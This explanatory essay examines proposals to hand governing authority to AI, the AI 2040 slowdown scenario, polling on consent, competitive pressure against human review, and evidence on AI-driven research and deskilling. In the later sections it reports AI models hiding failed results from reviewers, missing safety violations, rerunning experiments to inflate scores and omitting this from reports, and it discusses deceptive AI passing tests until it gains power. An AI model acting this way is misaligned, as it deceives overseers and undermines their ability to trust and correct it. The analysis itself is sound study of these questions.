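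Supporters also compare government to driving, according to Mills. Once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. By the same reasoning, it could be irrational or even unethical to refuse to give control to an AI that prevents disasters better than any person can. The comparison works well for decisions with an agreed measure of success, such as avoiding crashes, but less well for choosing a society's direction, since a passenger in a self-driving car still picks the destination.

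*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues for letting AIs make most high-stakes decisions, including ones that depend on moral judgement. The AIs would first have to be aligned, coherent and well tested, and their values would have to change as they reflect on moral questions. An AI with fixed values might preserve the moral mistakes of the people who trained it, as a machine built in 1700 might have preserved slavery. But if an AI's values can change, testing them today reveals less about how it will govern in fifty years.

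Others defend handing over decisions as a necessity. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* starts from the premise that sufficiently capable systems will become impossible to control. People would then let AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. The essay recommends doing this when the AIs are only slightly above the minimum level of capability. Unlike Alexander's position, this advice could be accepted by someone who regrets the need for it.

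### Alexander's five arrangements

Parekh lists five versions of handover from Alexander's essay and places them on a scale that begins with human government today. Their names mostly refer to familiar political ideas, whose usual meanings suggest how much authority each version would leave to people. Alexander may fill in the details differently.

| Version | What the name suggests | Authority left to people | Could people undo it? |
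|---|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | An AI guards the constitution, as Turkey's army claimed to guard Atatürk's secular republic | Ordinary government, until the AI thinks politicians have broken the rules | Only if the AI accepted its removal as constitutional |
| President Claude | An AI such as Anthropic's Claude runs the executive | A legislature, courts and elections | Yes, if people kept the power to dismiss it and officials obeyed them |
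| Parliament of Angels | Many benevolent AIs debate and make laws | Perhaps choosing or instructing the members | Yes, if people kept a working power to dissolve it |
| Night Watchman | An AI prevents violence and theft, like the minimal state of libertarian theory | Most matters that don't involve force | Probably not, because the AI would control the force |
| God | An AI arranges the world as it thinks best | Whatever the AI decides to leave | Only if the AI agreed |

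The writer Ruxandra Teslo thinks Alexander favours the fifth version. In the passage Teslo quotes, Alexander imagines telling a godlike AI "please arrange the world as you see fit", but only after people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. He could therefore support this version in principle and still oppose every handover proposed in his lifetime.

An AI with less authority can be harder to remove than one with more. An AI president could make far more decisions than an AI night watchman, but voters could replace it after four years if they still controlled the army. The night watchman might never interfere with schools or taxes, yet people could be unable to remove it even if everyone agreed it had made a terrible mistake. Guardians can also be hard to limit. Turkey's army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, and politicians needed decades to bring it under civilian control.

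Even a legal power to remove an AI might not last. A reader of *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* commented that people who want to be able to take authority back must keep their own decision-making institutions, but that this probably won't be enough. The reader suggested that the larger danger is that those institutions waste away. For example, a legislature that had approved an AI's budgets for thirty years could still vote to dismiss it, but might have no members who had ever written a budget.

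### AI 2040: a slowdown before the handover

The most concrete proposal for a handover is *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. The group's announcement describes it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments. The proposed plan, Plan A, delays it until 2040. Plan A differs from Plan C, in which careful companies race ahead of their rivals. Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the text, gave his own account of it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

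The scenario assumes that the United States makes only good choices, while every other country pursues its own interests and cheats when that pays. China agrees to a joint slowdown partly because it is behind, so an enforced tie would help it. Neither country has to trust the other:

1. **Late 2020s.** The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity that large data centres use, and move them to sites that both sides can inspect. The forecasters expect to find 98.5% of the chips. The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet, but they think it would take only one or two years to develop.
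2. **Early 2030s.** Existing companies train stronger AI in the monitored data centres. A ceiling limits what the systems may be able to do, and both countries raise it together.
3. **Mid-2030s.** Development pauses at about the level of the most brilliant humans. For several years, millions or billions of these AIs work on alignment and other problems inside secured data centres. AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people.
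4. **About 2040.** Once people are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned, they hand over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government.

The sovereignty layer includes the final say over nuclear weapons. Humans keep the policy layer, so an American president or a Chinese leader would still make day-to-day decisions. But if either attempted a coup or ordered an unprovoked nuclear strike, the AI would refuse. After the handover, the AIs could take as long as they needed to make superintelligence safe. In the scenario they begin soon afterward, but Alexander says this is only for the sake of the story and that people should wait until 2100 if the AIs advise it.

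People hand authority to AI in this plan because the slowdown can't last indefinitely. Alexander points out that nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for decades before the last one expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. China might also be hiding the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed, and the forecasters calculate that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them. Chips and software would keep improving until someone could train a dangerous AI on equipment too small for inspectors to find. An aligned AI with final authority could deal with all these dangers.

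Unequal growth could also break the agreement. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. If they started at the same size, the American economy would be about nine times as large as the Chinese one after ten years ((2.5/2)¹⁰ ≈ 9.3). The plan therefore confines AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties monitor. It also pays each citizen a dividend, which in the scenario rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

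Plan A is much more cautious than asking a godlike AI to arrange the world. It most resembles the Kemalist version, because elected politicians keep governing under a guardian that can stop them. But the boundary between policy and sovereignty would cause trouble, because the power to decide which disputes count as exceptions is itself a large part of sovereignty. Suppose an American president lost an election, alleged fraud and sent troops to seize voting machines. The AI would have to decide whether this was a lawful investigation or a coup, and its answer would determine who governed.

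The boundary also makes the handover hard to reverse. An AI guardian that surrendered the nuclear codes whenever a president demanded them could not stop a president from misusing them. Legislators could require the AI to give up the codes only after, for example, two votes of Congress a year apart. This would make the arrangement formally revocable, but the AI would still judge whether the members had voted freely.

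Politicians would first have to adopt the plan. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project announcement argues that the plan requires political leaders, by 2028, to share the AI safety community's view of the race, and that a worried government might instead take over the AI companies. Events in 2026 support these doubts. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Trump administration rejected calls for a slowdown in September, and that the president told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins".

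### Nobody knows how to check for benevolence

Teslo first objects to Alexander's condition that people satisfy themselves that an AI is fully aligned. Teslo finds it unclear how anyone could ever determine this. Even if a company tests an AI for years while people can correct it, the tests can't show what it will do once nobody can, because an AI that wanted power would have good reason to behave well until it gained power.

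A simple calculation shows why a long record of good behaviour may prove little. Suppose people begin with a probability *p* that an AI is benevolent, that a benevolent AI always passes their tests, and that a deceptive one passes with probability *q*. After the AI has passed, the probability that it is benevolent is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

If *p* is 90% and a deceptive AI would pass the test 95% of the time, a pass raises the probability only to 90.5%. If a deceptive AI would pass only 10% of the time, a pass raises it to 98.9%. More tests of the same kind may not help, because an AI that can pass one through deception can probably pass the others the same way. Even 98.9% leaves about a 1% chance of making a hostile AI permanently sovereign.

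Plan A answers this problem better than most proposals. During the 2030s, its safety depends on confining the AIs to data centres, so people can use them before trusting them. The data connections would be so slow that an AI would need decades to copy itself out. Researchers would create some misaligned AIs to learn how they behave. In the best case, the confined AIs would help design a more mathematical kind of system that people could prove to be aligned, or at least to accept correction.

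A proof would be much stronger evidence than a test, but it could show only that the system met a written specification. People would still have to decide whether the specification described good government. A specification that told the AI to prevent coups, for instance, would need a definition of a coup that worked in countries with very different constitutions. Alexander expects countries either to give AIs their own values or to leave the choice to companies and individuals. The AIs would then settle conflicts by bargaining that people couldn't follow. Citizens would have to accept the outcome without knowing what their AI had traded away.

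This objection is stronger against giving an AI power to act than against giving it only a power to refuse. A malicious AI with a veto over nuclear launches could leave a country unable to retaliate, but it couldn't use the veto to launch a missile. Stopping a coup might require more than a veto, including control of police or soldiers. People who favour a limited handover would have an easier case if they specified which powers the AI would lack.

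### Who has agreed to this?

Teslo also objects that nobody has explained how most of humanity would consent, and finds it hard to see what democracy would mean if people no longer decided their civilisation's direction. Under Plan A, other countries would join the agreement as what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", with access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. But about four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China, and China's own citizens couldn't vote its leaders out if they disliked the deal.

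The available polling suggests that Americans would refuse. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports a survey by Blue Rose Research of slightly more than 2,000 people, selected to represent American adults. It asked them about futures that AI companies present as successes:

| View | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
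| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would press a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

With this many respondents, sampling error alone would be about two percentage points either way, too little to change the overall result. The wording matters more, since the share opposed falls from 67% to 59% when the question changes from an AI-run future in general to living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Some of the remaining 41% may be undecided rather than in favour. People who want humans to make "all major decisions" might also accept a narrow AI veto over nuclear weapons. The survey is therefore good evidence that Americans dislike the general idea, but it doesn't show what they would think of Plan A after hearing the arguments.

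Many people also worry about how fast AI is advancing. Hendrix compared five national polls from 2026 and found that between 55% and 77% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The questions differed, which probably explains part of the range. None of the polls covered people in other countries, whom handing authority to AI would affect just as much.

A defender could reply that consent might come later, after the AI had proved itself in smaller jobs. Democracies have often adopted reforms that most people first opposed. This argument is reasonable if voters can still say no at each stage, but it doesn't justify companies building a superintelligence first and asking for consent afterwards, when refusing may no longer be possible. Teslo adds that Anthropic's head of alignment has put the risk of human extinction above 10%. If he is right, companies are exposing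 the public to that risk for a future that most people don't want.

### The value of ruling oneself

The essayist Jack Despain Zhou would object to handing authority to AI even if everyone could check its intentions. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) argues that perfect alignment is impossible because there is no single human will for an AI to be aligned with. One person can want both to save money and to spend it, and groups are even more divided. Zhou rejects the idea that people have a "coherent extrapolated volition", a consistent set of wishes that an AI could infer by considering what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

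On this view, people want things that no ruler can satisfy all at once, and the political contest between them is often productive. An AI that ended the contest would have to favour some people permanently, and the losers would be right to resist. In a country divided over whether religious schools should receive public money, the side that loses under an elected government can organise, persuade people and try again in four years. A sovereign AI might carefully explain why that side had lost, but they could not vote it out.

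Zhou also thinks the only future worth building lets people perfect themselves instead of having all their problems solved for them. He describes a friend who asked Claude to optimise a computer-assisted run through a Pokémon game and had a world record after a couple of days. The friend had never run the game himself and had skipped the work of learning how to set a record. If doing the work of self-government is valuable in a similar way, citizens lose something when an AI makes their laws, even if the laws are better.

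Many people would give up that value to save lives. Parents would hardly refuse a cure for their child because an AI had reformed the health service without them. Zhou's argument is more persuasive about permanent, general authority than about particular reforms, because people who keep the right to govern themselves can still decide to use an AI's advice. Zhou also says that no good comes of anyone taking absolute power, but a guardian with a narrow veto might prevent someone from doing so, which is a difficulty for the argument.

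Zhou ends his opening statement with "I do not consent." Under procedural theories of legitimacy, such a refusal carries weight even when the person is wrong about the results. One person's refusal can't settle the matter, since democracies routinely bind dissenters. But democracies also promise dissenters another vote, which an irreversible handover would take away.

### What Axios reported and what Amodei denied

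On 25 November, Mills reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep control. The article cited people familiar with internal discussions, but did not name the employees or estimate how many there were. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

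The headline referred to "surrendering human free will", but the article attributed to the employees only the view that humanity should surrender some decision-making power. Critics said this would put people on a slippery slope to losing free will. Amodei began his reply by calling the broader charge absurd. According to Castro, he wrote that gains in efficiency or security could never justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He compared the question to old arguments for autocracy, which he thought would be wrong even if autocrats decided faster. Axios stood by its report. Amodei's denial and the claim about his employees could both be true, because he was describing his own position rather than everything his staff believe.

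Amodei also said the article had blurred his distinction between governing society and completing a task like driving a car or writing software. He would slow or stop automation in some cases, such as if it threatened severe job losses or if AI helped build its successors without enough human supervision.

Some of his earlier remarks are harder to place on either side of this line. Mills quotes him saying in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would really want to turn decisions over to AI. This could describe an emergency braking system, which performs a task, or an AI that decides which patients receive scarce organs, which most people would consider a public decision. In a 2024 essay, he described an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. That would be governing by almost any definition,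 but he presented it as a possibility and said the AI's judgements could derive from human values. He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if AI would decide better.

Axios also cited an Anthropic slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz traces the slide to a 2023 presentation and doubts that it had full corporate approval. He concludes that Amodei's denial matches what Amodei has said publicly. He also considers the Axios framing uncharitable, since anyone who uses an AI to write software already lets it make some decisions.

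On 5 December, Williams wrote that he did not believe the denial, partly because other Anthropic leaders had been more explicit. He also describes handover as a mainstream view in effective altruism, a movement with considerable influence at the company. Parekh reports that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown spoke in 2025 of expecting a "handoff". This is some evidence of what the company's leaders think, but expecting a handoff is different from wanting one, and a colleague's opinion is weak evidence of Amodei's. The public record shows only that Amodei has plainly rejected AI government and has also described futures in which it would be hard to say who governed.

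Lovely questions what Amodei's commitment to democracy would mean in practice. In February, Amodei suggested that representative governments could have input into the document that sets out Claude's values, but said he wouldn't do this today because legislatures are so slow. He has also written that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027. If both statements are right, the technology may arrive before the democratic process he wants to govern it.

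Nobody has reliable figures on how many researchers favour a handover. Teslo estimated that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside AI companies holds some version of the view, and that it is more common among people in core roles at those companies. This is a guess based on conversations, and she published it only three weeks after moving to San Francisco. One person she met, who builds AI at a large company, expected a benevolent AI to rule but said this wasn't his preferred outcome. Survey researchers could count him as a supporter or an opponent depending on whether they asked what he expected or what he wanted.

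### Mowshowitz's challenge to the opponents

Opposing a handover is easier than describing a stable alternative. Castro reports that Altman has called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, has also spoken against it. Both run projects to build more capable systems. Mowshowitz wrote on 4 December that every alternative he knew of, except not building superintelligent AI at all, either involved something worse or would fall apart. He thinks most AI companies know that people don't want a handover but have nothing better to offer, so they talk about democracy and hope that somebody, perhaps with the AIs' help, will work out the rest.

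Mowshowitz gives the example of a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to keep people in control by using AI to monitor other AI. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. This would require a limit on the speed of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Mowshowitz accepts that the proposal describes a desirable path, but he doesn't regard it as a plan for getting there.

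His challenge is fair when aimed at executives who promise both superintelligence and permanent human control. But it doesn't give anyone the right to carry out a handover, since the lack of a good alternative isn't consent. His exception, in which governments agree never to build superintelligence, would also be hard to keep stable. Plan A sets a deadline because of hidden chips, improving software and lapsing treaties, and a permanent ban would face the same problems. Governments would have to enforce that ban for centuries, whereas Plan A needs its agreement to hold for little more than a decade.

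A ban would at least have more public support than a handover. It would also let people change their minds, because a country that hasn't built a superintelligence can still build one later. Without a ban, how long people could keep control depends on whether companies and governments that leave decisions to people can survive competition from rivals that hand them to AI.

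## Whether competition will push people out of decisions

Companies and governments may leave decisions to people because they don't want to lose control either. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed how nearly everyone lives but left people running the institutions that used them. They expect AI to spread the same way, over decades and under human direction.

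### Why people might keep control

A new technology passes through stages of different lengths. In Narayanan's software example, a large language model is an invention, a code editor built around it is a product, and people who use the editor to write simple apps are early adopters. Organisations then have to adapt their work to the technology, which usually takes longest. A model might pass every medical exam this year, but a hospital that wanted it to choose treatments would still have to run trials, retrain staff, connect the model to patient records and satisfy regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that in work where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI will lag decades behind what it can do.

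Narayanan and Kapoor also define control broadly. A bank can control an AI without anyone approving each payment by limiting which accounts it can access, logging everything it does, and automatically stopping it after an unusual run of payments. They expect a growing share of human work to be this kind of supervision. Businesses have a reason to supervise AI because poorly supervised AI makes expensive mistakes, and the law can strengthen that incentive where it is too weak.

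The history of driverless taxis partly supports them. In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended the company's driverless permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024, while its rival Waymo kept expanding. But this accident happened in public, in a state that could take the cars off the road. Under Robodebt, the harm fell on the people who received false demands, and the government continued the scheme for years.

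*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection has force, because earlier machines such as the steam engine could not learn to do their supervisors' jobs. The reply also argues from competition when it warns the United States against slowing its defences while adversaries speed up their attacks.

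Narayanan and Kapoor have answered their critics in several follow-ups. In "AGI is not a milestone", from May 2025, they argued that no threshold of capability will bring sudden effects. In a guide to their thesis that September, they addressed the objection that hundreds of millions of people had quickly adopted ChatGPT. They replied that the number of users doesn't measure how much those users have changed the way they work. This is a good answer about the past but a less reassuring one about the future, because AI could do some of the adapting itself, for instance by connecting a hospital's old databases.

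### Who benefits from talk of inevitability

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, distrusts the idea that superintelligence is inevitable. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), he observes that the people who spread this idea are often building the technology, and that they present themselves as the only ones who can keep everybody else safe from it. Once the public accepts the forecast, it stops asking whether anyone should build superintelligence, and a small group of technologists gets to decide the future.

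A forecaster can have something to gain and still be right, and researchers with no AI company to promote have also warned that people could lose control. The more important implication of O'Sullivan's charge is that managers who believe every rival will automate may do so too. Whether that belief makes a difference depends on the kind of race they are in.

### How a race could remove people

Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes why AI companies have a strong incentive to take people out of the research process. The first company to automate research could gain a decisive advantage over the rest. Mowshowitz doubts that any alternative to a handover would be stable, largely because of this kind of pressure.

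Ordinary businesses could face the same pressure. Suppose two insurers each decide whether to keep the staff who review their AI's decisions. The table gives invented figures for one insurer's annual profit, in millions of dollars.

| | Rival keeps reviewers | Rival drops reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer keeps reviewers | 10 | 4 |
| Insurer drops reviewers | 14 | 8 |

Each insurer earns more by dropping its reviewers, whatever its rival does, so both drop them and earn 8 instead of 10. A penalty of 5 for dropping reviewers would reduce the bottom row to 9 and 3. Each insurer would then earn more by keeping them, whatever its rival did. The law can end this race if it applies to every competitor.

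The result changes if customers leave over mistakes. Suppose there is no penalty, but an insurer that is the only one to drop its reviewers earns 9 instead of 14 because some customers move to its more careful rival. Each insurer then does best by copying the other. Both keep their reviewers if each expects the other to, and both drop them if they have become convinced that nobody can stop automation. As O'Sullivan's critique suggests, claims that automation is inevitable could therefore make it happen in this market, though they would make no difference in the first.

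Dependence can then make the change hard to reverse, as it did in the hypothetical benefits office. Once an insurer has built its budgets, contracts and procedures around the AI, going back costs more each year, while handing over one more decision costs very little. Dependence could therefore keep the process going even after the competition that may have started it has eased.

Insurers share a government that can bind them all, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states have no such authority above them, so each relies on its own strength. They expect AI chips to become a basis of national power, because a country with more chips could run more AI workers. They think it is increasingly essential to adopt AI-enabled weapons and carefully bring AI into military command, but they also count the erosion of control among AI's dangers to national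 security. In their view, voluntary pauses by companies cannot stop governments from competing.

How far competition pushes people out of decisions depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Warships already carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because sailors can't react in time. Nuclear powers, by contrast, have kept people in charge of launch decisions even though leaders might have only minutes to decide. A country that launched on a false alarm could be destroyed in retaliation, so it is worth waiting for a person to decide.

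Hendrycks and colleagues think states can deter one another from racing for dominance by threatening to sabotage any AI project that seems aimed at it. That threat might discourage a reckless rush to superintelligence, but it would do little to prevent slower losses of control, because a government that automates its tax office or its hospitals gives rivals no reason to attack.

### The price of checking every decision

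The commercial pressure comes from the cost of human review, as an invented example shows. An insurer's AI settles claims, and a human reviewer who costs $40 an hour needs three minutes to check each one. Checking every claim takes five reviewers and $200 an hour when there are 100 claims an hour, but 500 reviewers and $20,000 an hour when there are 10,000.

Review costs $2 a claim in both cases, so growth alone doesn't make it unaffordable. The insurer is under pressure because the AI is much cheaper than the people checking it. If the AI costs 5 cents a claim, a competitor without reviewers can settle claims for about a fortieth of the cost. It can also answer customers in seconds, while the insurer's customers have to wait for a reviewer.

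The insurer could choose to check only some of the claims. Suppose the AI gets 1% of all claims wrong, which is 100 an hour at the higher volume, and each error costs the insurer $50. Suppose too that the 5% of claims the AI is least certain about include 70 of those 100 errors. Assume, generously, that reviewers catch every error they see.

| At 10,000 claims an hour | Reviewers | Cost of review | Errors missed | Cost of errors | Total cost per hour |
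|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every claim | 500 | $20,000 | 0 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Check a random 2% | 10 | $400 | 98 | $4,900 | $5,300 |
| Check the 5% the AI is least sure about | 25 | $1,000 | 30 | $1,500 | $2,500 |
| Check nothing | 0 | $0 | 100 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Checking only the exceptions is cheapest, but it lets the AI choose which cases people see. Reviewers never see the 30 errors the AI makes confidently. If an update doubled these errors, the number of flagged claims might not change, and the staff would have no sign of the problem.

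Random sampling catches hardly any of the errors, but it allows reviewers to estimate how many there are. In an eight-hour day, the ten reviewers check 1,600 claims and expect to find 16 errors. If the error rate doubled, they would find about 32 and know that something was wrong. But they would probably miss a rare fault. If the AI mishandled one claim an hour from people with an unusual disability, a day's sample would have about a 15% chance (1 − 0.98⁸) of including any of those eight claims. Claimants also still need a right to appeal, even when the estimate of the average error rate is good.

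The insurer could combine the two methods by checking the flagged claims and a random 2% of the others. This would take 35 reviewers and cost $1,400 an hour, so sensible oversight can be affordable. The insurer would have good quality control but almost no ability to work without the AI. If the system failed, the 35 reviewers could handle only 700 of the 10,000 claims arriving each hour.

Legal liability can change which of the four choices is cheapest. Once each error costs the insurer more than about $630, that choice is to check every claim. A law that made the insurer pay $1,000 for every wrong decision would therefore give it a business reason to employ all 500 reviewers, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope. But the business case for human review weakens as AI gets more accurate. If the AI made only a tenth as many errors, the threshold would rise to about $6,300. People who want to keep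 human judgement in decisions for other reasons, such as accountability or the ability to take the work back, can't rely on the cost of mistakes to preserve it.

### AI that builds AI

If competition pushes people out of decisions, AI companies are a likely place for it to happen first. Their work is already digital, their staff build the tools they use, and few rules require anyone to approve an experiment. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute (November 2026) describes AI agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects, AI systems also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

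The institute's directors had raised the subject the day before in a letter to Britain's prime minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee, and *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes the committee's exchange on AI. The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" about how far it would go, but believed that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it.

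*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports two company figures from the letter. At Anthropic, AI led 26% of research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the value of the work researchers gave to AI agents in September, measured by usage, was about twice the researchers' pay, excluding shares.

The Anthropic figure is a striking change for six months and is hard to reconcile with a general expectation that adoption takes decades. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that an AI laboratory doesn't face a hospital's obstacles to adoption. Neither Anthropic's figure nor OpenAI's measures who makes the important decisions. For example, an AI can lead a project to make training code run faster after a person has decided that speed matters more than safety testing that month. OpenAI's figure measures how much AI its researchers use,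 not how much they discover with it.

The letter is also relevant to whether companies could replace human reviewers with AI ones. According to Faisal, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and found that it hid failed results from reviewers. When Astra reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. In 85% of runs, it suspected that it was being tested. A company that used such a model to check other models would save a great deal of money, but it would still need people to check the model's reviews.

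Competition can also come from attackers. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026 it was doubling in under five months, a rate of more than fivefold a year, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. Organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks to Britain's cybersecurity agency in November than in the previous six months combined. A hospital whose attackers act within seconds has good reason to let software shut down a network without waiting for human approval.

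### The test that the models failed

Independent research takes more than completing assigned tasks. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) at the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI models can do such research. They chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nor Anthropic's Fable 5 had seen the paper describing it. They asked both models to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one, giving each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

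Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. After Owen and Bye adjusted for this and left out improvements that broke the rules, the figure fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, although they had noted in their own records that this would inflate the result. Sol left the repeated runs out of its report, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. Owen and Bye conclude that people would have to check all such work carefully, which would reduce the savings from using AI.

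Newer models still fell short of the original paper's results, even though they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the human method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to build the same method but abandoned it after several failed experiments. The models therefore had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, criticizes most tests of AI agents' research ability for using narrow tasks in which success is easy to verify. It reports two case studies in which agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper and the human authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both pieces of work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2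 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee doing everyday work.

These results are good evidence that companies still needed human researchers in autumn 2026, but weak evidence about 2028. Owen and Bye compared the models with a single invention, and note that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. The models' misleading reports give a careful company a reason to keep people checking, but a company in a hurry might skip the checks and so build its next system on results that weren't real.

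### What would count for each side

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, from Epoch AI, divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far AI automates it. The average rating will probably rise whichever side is right. The ratings for choosing research directions and judging results would be more informative, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep this kind of work.

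According to FutureSearch, Google lists its thresholds for automated AI research as not reached by its model Gemini 4 Argon. FutureSearch gives a roughly 30% chance that Google will report crossing one by late 2027. Crossing one would show that AI could do the research, but Google might still leave the main decisions to people.

The clearest evidence would come from places where organisations had a real choice.

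| What to observe | Would suggest that people can keep control | Would suggest that competition pushes them out |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that keep human review | They hold their market share because they make fewer costly mistakes | They lose customers to companies without it, even after those companies have paid for their errors |
| Research decisions at AI companies | People regularly reject projects that AI proposes, and the company keeps up with its rivals | People approve nearly everything because stopping to judge it would put the company behind |
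| The years after a serious accident | Organisations bring back human checks and keep them | They bring back the checks, then drop them when a rival pulls ahead |
| Laws that require human review | Companies comply and remain competitive | Companies move the work to countries without such laws |
| Practice runs without AI | Staff can still do the essential work | They can do less of it each year |

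The answer may differ between industries. Hospitals could keep doctors in charge for decades while AI companies and armies hand decisions to AI much sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor would then be right about most workplaces, but people could still lose control of the technology those workplaces depend on. Agreements between governments to slow AI development would also make the two arguments harder to compare, because they would remove some of the pressure that the competition argument predicts.

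One test of whether people are still deciding would be to compare how often reviewers change a decision with how often the AI makes a mistake. This would be a better test than counting the decisions that people sign. If the AI gets 100 of every 10,000 claims wrong and reviewers change only one, people have largely stopped deciding, even if a person signs every claim.

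## Whether relying on AI weakens judgement and oversight

A reviewer who signs off on every claim an AI has assessed may have lost the skill to judge claims herself, or she may still have it but accept the AI's answer without using it. Talking to the AI may have changed her beliefs about who deserves help. Or she may dislike making hard choices and be glad to leave them to the AI. Writers often call all of these dependence, but the remedies differ. For example, practising without AI could restore a lost skill, but it wouldn't correct a false belief.

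### Losing a skill, or never learning it

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it for some patients but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

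Zhou (2025) warns in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways Budzyń and colleagues couldn't adjust for. The researchers also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which could affect what they found. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas and cancers as before, although these were too rare for a sensitive comparison. A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other direct evidence that doctors perform worse without AI after using it.

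A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

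| | Before AI | With AI | After giving it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

In the Norwegian trial, neither group did significantly worse at the end than at the start. But the trial could have missed a modest decline, because it counted only larger polyps and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, so their loss may be a temporary habit that fades once the software is gone. Zhou cites an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes moved around the screen less when the software was on, which suggests how such a habit could form.

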